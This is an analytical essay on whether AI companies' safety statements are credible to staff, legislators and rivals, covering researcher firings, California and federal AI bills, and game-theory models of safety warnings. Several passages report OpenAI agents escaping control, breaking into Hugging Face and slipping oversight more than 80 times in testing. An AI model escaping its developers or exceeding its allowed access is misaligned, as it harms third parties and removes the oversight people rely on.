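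In March, OpenAI employees could apparently criticize the Pentagon deal without losing their jobs. Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher who had posted that he didn't think the deal "was worth it", later wrote that he was proud to work somewhere "where people can speak their mind". By October, some people at OpenAI were less sure that employees could speak freely.

That month, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety staff: Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics,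 Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

The three gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they also published. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the company's norms as they then stood:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and the letter says OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation as it went along.
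- Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and its IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything and that senior people supported the work. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

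Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people it finds inconvenient. The written policies from that summer would show whether the rules were clear, and OpenAI's disciplinary records would show whether it treated similar breaches by other staff the same way. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons to withhold such records, but until someone independent sees them, outsiders have little basis for choosing between the accounts.

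Whoever is right, other employees can't be sure what is safe to say if they don't know what the three did wrong. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become "afraid to speak" and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

Fear also makes employees' silence harder to interpret. Suppose ten researchers would know about a serious safety problem, and each has a 20% chance of speaking out, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten would stay quiet is only about 11%, so outsiders can be somewhat reassured if nobody complains. If dismissals cut each researcher's chance of speaking out to 5%, all ten would stay quiet about 60% of the time, and outsiders could learn very little from their silence.

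### How much to read into a departure

People who leave over safety tend to be more worried than their colleagues or better able to afford leaving, so they are not a representative sample of staff. Coxon could give up his Anthropic shares partly because he still had some from OpenAI. A longtime employee may keep a large stake in a company after leaving, and so has a financial reason not to criticize it. A confidentiality agreement can also prevent former employees from describing the facts that would make their warnings convincing. An outsider reading a vague resignation letter often can't tell whether the writer had nothing specific to report or wasn't allowed to share details.

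The people who stay are not representative either. If 30 of a company's 100 safety staff are seriously worried and 20 of them resign, the worried share falls from 30% to 12.5%, even though the company is no safer. A later staff survey could then look reassuring only because most of the worried staff had left.

A departure is most informative when the person gave up something valuable, had direct access to the matter in dispute, and makes a claim that others can check. Coxon gave up shares but mostly offered a judgment about the future. Kalinowski gave up a senior job and complained about how OpenAI had reached its decision, a claim that colleagues could confirm or deny. OpenAI fired the other three researchers, so their departure is little evidence of whether they were sincere, but they made detailed claims that company records could settle.

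### Whether safety positions attract staff

If researchers prefer to work for careful companies, the hiring benefits of a public safety position can offset its drawbacks. During the Pentagon dispute, Reuters reported that Amodei could not back down without alienating employees and consumers "who have flocked to Anthropic because of his stance", as quoted by The Decoder. That is a reporter's assessment rather than a count of hires. Claude's rise in the App Store is evidence about users rather than employees, and Kalinowski's resignation is a single case. Coxon's career doesn't settle the question, since he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and then left Anthropic over safety too.

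Hiring records would be better evidence, particularly for candidates who had offers from both companies. But if 60% of 200 candidates accepted Anthropic's offer before the dispute and 66% of another 200 accepted afterward, the difference could easily be due to chance. A larger increase might have a financial explanation, because Anthropic's annualized revenue had just grown from $14 billion to roughly $19 billion in a few weeks, which may have made its shares more attractive to recruits. Researchers could ask candidates why they chose one company, and check whether those who mentioned safety had turned down more money.

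If positions on safety do attract staff, hiring those people would make it harder for a company such as Anthropic to abandon the positions, because people who joined for that reason are the most likely to quit if the company changes course. The threat of their leaving is weaker if they have nowhere better to go, and Coxon complained that neither of the companies he had worked for was acting responsibly.

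## Statements to regulators and legislators

Legislators can bind every AI company at once, whereas researchers who think all the companies are careless can't solve the problem by changing employers. AI companies therefore have strong reasons to care what legislators believe.

An AI company that warns legislators about danger may want to prevent or weaken a strict rule. Or it may want a rule that binds its rivals too, so that they can't get ahead by skipping precautions. A company with either aim might publicly support regulation.

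Suppose Northlake already spends 4 a year on safety tests and its main rival spends nothing. A bill requiring both companies to run those tests would cost the rival 4 and Northlake nothing extra, so Northlake has a reason to support it. If a stricter bill would cost Northlake another 10, it might support the first bill mainly to persuade legislators that they don't need the stricter one. Whatever its motive, its chief executive can truthfully tell a hearing that Northlake favors regulation.

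A company's position on a specific bill is informative, but the amendments it requests are more so because they show which duties it wanted to avoid. Federal lobbying reports are less useful. They list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but the company doesn't have to disclose which side it took.

### Two companies and four bills

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said for years that governments should regulate advanced AI. Their positions on actual bills have differed more.

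| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024, vetoed) | Asked for amendments, then was cautiously favorable | Opposed it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025, now law) | Endorsed it | Asked California to accept other commitments as compliance |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025, now law) | Criticized the first version, welcomed the final one | Welcomed the final version |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress, 2026, pending) | Circulated a draft bill of its own | Backed its independent audits |

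SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred and to drop a proposed new agency. The legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor that month, arguing that Congress should set the rules. Newsom vetoed the bill.

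*Artificial Guarantees*, the campaign group ControlAI's list of alleged inconsistencies, contrasts Amodei's warning of large-scale destruction within one to three years with Anthropic's lobbying on safety enforcement in California. It describes the July letter fairly, but not the August one. Someone can also believe in a danger and think a particular enforcement power is badly designed.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before its final passage. The company gave up little by doing so, because the law mostly requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and Anthropic already had one. OpenAI also had one, but it asked for something different. Its head of global affairs wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to treat a company as compliant if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and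 Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code, and it already had a federal agreement to test models.

Charitably, OpenAI wanted to avoid writing the same report three times, and federal testers do have security clearances and expertise that a state lacks. A skeptic would point out that OpenAI would have satisfied California by doing what it had already agreed to do elsewhere. If California had offered to accept the same documents while keeping its own power to punish false ones, OpenAI would have accepted if its concern was paperwork, but might have refused if the skeptic is right.

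New York's legislature first passed a RAISE Act that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, objected that its fines could endanger smaller companies, although the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. Clark may have misread the bill or thought legislators would have more sympathy for small companies than for Anthropic. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version much closer to SB 53.

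The two companies also differ somewhat in their political spending. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that ran ads against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state assembly. Brockman gave the money personally, so it is better evidence of his own views than of OpenAI's policy.

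### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, *Politico* obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

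Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. The court would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

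Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that congressional staff had wanted to see what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. He wrote that some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing AI development, were too new to turn into legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Mowshowitz answered that circulating a bill amounts to telling Congress what you want. Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). On December 7, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026).

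Hashim attributes the draft's caution to Anthropic's treatment by the Trump administration, which had suspended one of its models in June. A company that has just lost a product to a sudden order has good reason to want a judge involved. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in 2024 Anthropic had already asked California to limit enforcement before harm occurs. Either Anthropic has a settled view that officials are bad at judging danger in advance, or it has a settled interest in keeping them from interfering. The revised draft may help show which. If it keeps the instruction to weigh the developer's losses without adding a matching one about public safety, it will be hard to call the omission an oversight.

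The revised FRONTIER Act will test OpenAI's support for outside audits. In September, the company endorsed the bill's requirement for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The version then before Congress would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53. Representative Lori Trahan's new version leaves stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two other new bills that also do this. If OpenAI drops its support for the FRONTIER Act, the audits were probably not what it valued most.

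One of the new bills, the SAFE AI Act, would let federal officials limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI have called for some way to slow down together. We should learn more from whether they endorse, oppose or try to amend this bill than from another essay by them.

### Do safety warnings shut out competitors?

Critics have long accused leading AI companies of warning about catastrophe to get rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The charge gained force in May 2023, when Altman suggested to senators that a new agency should license the most capable models. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself.

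The accusation is plausible because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a law costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of its revenue and might do so gladly, while a company with $100 million in revenue pays 20%.

But legislators can exempt small companies. SB 53's heaviest duties, for example, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Lehane's letter asked California to keep exempting smaller developers, which a company trying to crush them would be unlikely to do. The exemption doesn't fully solve the problem, since a growing rival will eventually exceed the revenue threshold.

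The companies' lobbying is also hard to reconcile with this version of the charge. A company that wanted a high barrier should have welcomed SB 1047, but OpenAI opposed it and Anthropic worked to soften it. Their record better fits another kind of capture, in which companies support mild rules to avoid strict ones. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research arguing that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI companies.

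Tran and colleagues tested the related worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantial comments responding to 40 federal requests for views on AI policy and extracted the evidence each one cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence overall than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

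That result is weak evidence about private influence. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, went directly to congressional offices and would not have appeared in the data. Counting citations also can't show whose comments officials followed. Tran and colleagues repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's caution that a rule can match a group's preferences even if the group hasn't captured anyone. To show capture, an investigator would need to find that officials changed a clause because a company asked and that the change made the public worse off.

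Some groups that don't sell AI products also want regulation. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate for mandatory standards and independent audits, and insisted that the government, "not AI companies", set the standards. A legislator can accept the case for regulating AI and still distrust the wording that AI companies prefer.

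### How SB 53 makes statements costly

Until recently, an AI company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, California can punish the company, a constraint known in signaling theory as "tying hands."

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for catastrophic capabilities, secures its models and manages the risks of using them internally. The company decides what to promise on each topic. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It can therefore weaken a promise up to 30 days before explaining why, and the section sets no standard for the quality of the justification.

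The section also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about following their own frameworks. It isn't limited to official reports, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview.

SB 53 makes an exception for a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. In the first Northlake example, the head of safety made a false claim in good faith because of clumsy testing. To qualify for the exception, the company would also need to show that relying on those tests was reasonable.

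The ban is narrower than it appears because it depends on how California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines catastrophic risk. The Act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would usually fall outside the ban.

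The penalties are also small. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A California Assembly committee record shows that legislators amended the bill to lower the maximum from $10 million and add the good-faith exception. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. A company might worry more about an investigation that forced it to hand over internal emails than about the fine.

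The first public accusation that a company had violated California's new AI safety law came within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behavior at that level and that OpenAI didn't appear to have used them. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the report released with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

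OpenAI may simply have written an unclear sentence. But it wrote the rule, interpreted it and published the interpretation only when the rule became inconvenient. It also admitted it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Internal messages from before the release could show how its staff read the sentence. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

### Europe's Code and consumer law

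The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to write a safety framework and to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. They must publish summaries only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The full reports are therefore written mainly for officials, and outsiders may never see them.

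Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company for, among other things, giving officials incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, so lying to the AI Office could cost far more than violating SB 53.

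Consumer-deception law is older and covers more subjects. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the commission looks for a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. California's Unfair Competition Law is similarly broad. A public prosecutor has to show that a statement was likely to deceive people, but not that the company intended to. Courts tend to dismiss vague boasts as puffery, so a company takes less legal risk by claiming "industry-leading safeguards" than by saying "we monitor every test".

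States are already using these laws. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings about ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. That maximum is a hundredth of SB 53's, but the total could be much larger if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

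### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits it made by breaking the law. The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law rather than SB 53.

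The suit relies on OpenAI's own safety statements in two ways. First, Bonta accuses the company of misleading customers and the public by assuring them that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Second, he points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and argues that the attack was therefore foreseeable.

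OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the break-in and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta says the company has given investigators little beyond public information and redacted messages, though it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

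No court has yet ruled on any of this. If staff saw the alerts and executives kept promising constant oversight, the promises were dishonest, but if nobody saw the alerts, OpenAI may have believed its assurances, even though they were wrong. Monitoring logs and messages from those weeks should settle whether anyone saw the alerts, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways for outsiders to get those records. The nuisance claim could succeed either way, because it depends on the danger OpenAI created rather than on what it told people.

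### Whether liability makes companies say less

A company that can be sued for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. SB 53 makes this easy because it lets each company write its own framework. Suppose Northlake is considering a promise that outside experts will test every model for eight weeks. It expects a 10% chance of breaking the promise, and a breach would do it 30 units of harm, so the expected harm is 3 units. If the specific promise would earn trust worth only 2 units more than "appropriate external testing" would, Northlake will choose the vague phrase, even if it intends to do the full eight weeks whenever it can.

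Warnings also carry a legal risk. Anthropic told investors that its statements about risk might be used against it in court. Weeks later, on November 12, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman, Amodei and other executives on the danger and then adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It also quotes an amended version of Anthropic's prospectus that was two days old.

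SB 53's ban on misleading statements seems unlikely to stop companies from discussing catastrophic risk altogether. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, argued that the ban gives them a reason to avoid the subject. But the law also requires large developers to publish their risk assessments, so they can't stay silent, and a company that hides a danger can face a suit like Florida's. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI also issued some of their starkest warnings after SB 53 took effect, though that summer's break-ins had given them more to warn about.

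The law is more likely to discourage specific promises than warnings. Researchers could test this by counting the commitments in each company's framework that are precise enough for an outsider to detect a breach, before and after January 2026. If large developers cut theirs from 40 to 25 while companies below the $500 million threshold kept theirs at 20, the law would be a likely cause. Legislators could limit the damage by setting minimum standards, as the coalition asked the Senate to do, because companies couldn't weaken those standards by rewriting their own frameworks.

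## Statements to rival companies

A company that can't get a law to bind its rivals can still try to influence them with safety statements. Competitors that privately agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, so they have a reason to make these statements in public essays and policies.

### What a company wants from its rivals

A company may want its rivals to match its restraint. Suppose Northlake and its only rival each choose between careful and fast development. Each gets 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are fast. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the fast one gets 8. Northlake does better by being careful only if the chance that its rival will be careful too is more than two in three, so a believable statement from the rival could change what Northlake does.

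A bare promise may not be believable, though. A rival that plans to go fast would make the same promise to persuade Northlake to be careful, because it then gets 8 instead of 4. If being the only fast company were worth 12, each would go fast whatever it expected the other to do, and only a penalty for breaking the promise would help.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice even if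 they joined for another reason, which would mislead competitors.

A company might instead want a rival to give up. Announcing a big lead can have that effect if the rival thinks it can't catch up. If the lead looks small, the same announcement gives the rival a reason to hurry.

A company may also want a shared standard so that it doesn't have to trust anyone's promise. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would develop tests for advanced models. It would resemble the authority that oversees US brokers, and the industry would probably have to fund it, according to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

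### When a warning makes rivals speed up

A safety warning can reveal how advanced a company is, because a company usually needs a powerful model before it can discover such a model's dangers. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyzes what happens when a competitor draws that conclusion.

In the model, a lab knows whether its tests have found a dangerous capability and whether it has reached a research milestone that puts it ahead of its rival, though not so far that the rival can't catch up. The rival knows neither. Labs that have reached the milestone find dangers more often, but other labs find them too. A lab that has found a danger can publish proof of it or stay silent. The proof can't be faked, and it contains nothing about the milestone. Outside defenders use it to reduce the risk, for example by fixing vulnerable software. The rival decides whether to speed up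 its own research.

The lab gains *b* by publishing, which includes a lower chance of an accident and any outside reward. Preparing the proof takes resources, and the amount varies from case to case. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses *K<sub>H</sub>* and any other lab loses a smaller amount, *K<sub>L</sub>*, because it has less of a lead to protect.

The rival gains *v<sub>H</sub>* by speeding up if the lab is advanced and only *v<sub>L</sub>* if it isn't. Speeding up costs the rival *c*, plus *h* once it knows the danger is real, since rushing is then riskier. It should therefore speed up only if the chance that the lab is advanced is at least

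*u* = (*c* + *h* − *v<sub>L</sub>*) / (*v<sub>H</sub>* − *v<sub>L</sub>*).

Let *q* be the share of advanced labs among those with dangerous findings. A warning never provokes the rival if *q* is at most *u*, but does so at least some of the time if *q* is higher.

In Ding's numerical example, *v<sub>H</sub>* is 10, *v<sub>L</sub>* is 0, and *c* and *h* are both 3, so the threshold is 60%. *q* is 70%, which is above the threshold, so warnings provoke pursuit. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 3 and any other lab loses 1. The cost of preparing the proof is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. Now suppose the benefit of publishing is 3.3.

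If the rival ignored warnings, advanced labs and other labs would publish them equally often. 70% of warnings would then come from advanced labs, so ignoring them would be a mistake. If the rival always sped up after a warning, an advanced lab would publish only when its loss from providing the proof was below 0.3, while other labs would publish whenever theirs was below 2.3. Only 23% of warnings would then come from advanced labs, so speeding up would also be a mistake.

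The outcome lies in between. The rival speeds up with probability *b*/*b*†, where

*b*† = *K<sub>H</sub>* + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K<sub>H</sub>* − *K<sub>L</sub>*) / (*q* − *u*) = 3 + (0.3 × 0.6 × 2) / 0.1 = 6.6.

That probability is 50% when the benefit is 3.3. An advanced lab expects to lose 1.5 from pursuit, so it publishes when the loss from providing the proof is less than the remaining 1.8, which happens 15% of the time. Other labs expect to lose only 0.5 from pursuit and publish 23% of the time. Advanced labs therefore withhold more often, even though their evidence is just as good. Now 60% of warnings come from advanced labs, so the rival does equally well by speeding up or keeping to its plan.

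Suppose a government then decides to reward warnings, which doubles the benefit to 6.6.

| | Benefit of 3.3 | Benefit of 6.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that publish a dangerous finding | 15% | 30% |
| Other labs that publish one | 23% | 47% |
| Chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 50% | 100% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.035 | +0.07 |

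The reward encourages more labs to publish, including advanced ones. That would make a warning stronger evidence of progress, but the rival responds by speeding up more often, which keeps some advanced labs silent. Labs issue twice as many warnings, and each is twice as likely to provoke the rival, so the rival speeds up four times as often. Checking only whether the published warnings were accurate and who issued them would not reveal a problem.

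The last row assumes, as Ding does, that defenders lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and that a faster rival raises it by 4. Warnings do more harm than good when the benefit exceeds 4.95. In this model, warnings always reduce the risk if there are no outside rewards, because a lab that gains only from preventing an accident wouldn't publish if doing so made one more likely. But Ding counts publicity as an outside reward, and AI companies get plenty of it from their warnings, so this result may not apply to them.

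A confidential channel to defenders would make the rival less likely to speed up after a public warning. If using the channel were worth only 0.25 less to the advanced lab than warning publicly, the rival would speed up after about 8% of public warnings instead of 50%, because the lab would switch to the confidential channel if the rival sped up any more often.

There is little evidence that real companies behave this way. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. That shows a company reacting to news of progress, but the news wasn't a safety warning. Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview was a warning, but it included benchmark results, so rivals could read about the model's abilities directly. Ding concedes that public records can't show whether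 the announcement changed OpenAI's schedule.

### When rivals suspect exaggeration

The rival in Ding's model never doubts that the danger is real. Actual competitors might doubt it, since a company gains if its warning persuades the others to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), focuses on this suspicion. In it, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

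One result is a "hysteresis trap", in which labs demand too much evidence before they act because they fear falling behind their rivals. As a simplified example, suppose a safety project costs a lab 2 units and would prevent a disaster that would cost it 20. The lab should start the project once it thinks the chance of disaster is 10%. But if the project would also let a rival take the lead, costing the lab another 8, the lab will wait until the chance reaches 50%. If a warning raises both labs' estimates to 30%, neither acts, although both would gain by acting together.

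The other result, from the ICML model, is that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A lab that ran 20 tests and found danger in two might show its rival only those two, and a rival that expects this will discount even an honest warning.

In both models, a true warning can fail to slow a competitor. Ding's rival believes the warning and speeds up because of what it reveals about the sender's lead, while the ICML rival may not believe it at all. Ding rules out disbelief by assuming that nobody can fake the proof. Ding's results also require that the rival has a real chance of catching up. If the lead were too big to close, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced labs would be more willing to publish. The constant 60% in the table is more fragile, because it requires the rival's cost of speeding up to be a single known number.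 If that cost varied, the figure would rise with the reward, though by less than if the rival didn't react.

Together, the models suggest that the competitors best able to check a warning are those with similar technology, but that a competitor only slightly behind is also well placed to catch up. Huamani reports that Musk has suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each new AI model. They could then verify its dangers, but they would also see exactly what it could do. Clark (2026), citing a game-theory paper from researchers at MIT and Columbia, writes in *Import AI 468* that a successful slowdown needs trust and transparency. An independent evaluator might provide some of both by confirming a danger to competitors without showing them the model.

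### Promises that depend on competitors

Some safety frameworks contain promises that depend on what other companies do. A competitor can read such a promise as an assurance that the company will act if its rivals do, or as a way for the company to avoid acting if they don't.

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI allows itself to adjust its required safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

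This clause mainly gives OpenAI a way out, because a competitor's behavior can loosen OpenAI's requirements but never tighten them. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI is at 80 when a competitor releases a dangerous model at 30. The requirement to stay stronger than the competitor would let OpenAI drop to 31. If every company had the same clause, one careless developer could lead them all to weaken their safeguards, unless the condition about overall risk prevented it. OpenAI can fairly reply that strict safeguards achieve less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The clause might also deter competitors from being careless, since they would know that OpenAI won't stay slow while they take the market.

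The competitor appendix in Anthropic's RSP mostly covers how Anthropic will respond when competitors have strong safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own models until it can. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it but doesn't necessarily promise to delay its models.

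The promise to match careful competitors is closer to an assurance, because competitors can trigger it by being careful and proving it. But the conditions are hard to meet. If there were four competitors and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 41% chance of getting such evidence about all four. "Highly capable" is also a high bar, roughly meaning a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automation that doubles the pace of AI progress.

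The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything if one serious competitor is careless and Anthropic has no clear lead. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to. It argues that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". For that reason, it dropped its earlier commitment to act whatever its competitors did.

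The most important wording is what a company will do when it isn't sure about its competitors. Anthropic says it often won't be sure, and its promise to match competitors has no force without strong evidence. Anthropic would give a much firmer assurance if it promised to delay unless an outside evaluator found that a named competitor was careless. OpenAI's clause would also seem less like a way out of its commitments if an outsider had to confirm the competitor's conduct and OpenAI promised to restore its safeguards once the competitor improved.

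### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Conditional promises can leave every company waiting for another to go first. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on AI that helps build its successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes Anthropic's call for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". In a passage quoted in Downes's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it wanted. For its part, Anthropic offered to do research and work on the systems that a credible slowdown would require, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement* (2026).

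According to Tom's Hardware, the same report revealed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. So a competitor that read Anthropic's case for slowing down also learned how much Anthropic had automated its own programming. Anthropic needed some evidence that the danger was close, but it could have given the figure to governments privately.

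OpenAI also published a policy paper in June, in which it predicted that self-improving AI would "increase competitive pressures among developers and nations" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, describes both companies' papers as calls for a global slowdown and notes that both released new flagship models in the same fortnight. The releases don't show that either company was insincere, though they look hypocritical. In the Northlake example, a company that would gladly slow down with its rival gains nothing by slowing down alone.

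On September 12, Amodei called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
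- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese companies. He did not offer to slow down indefinitely, even as part of a group.

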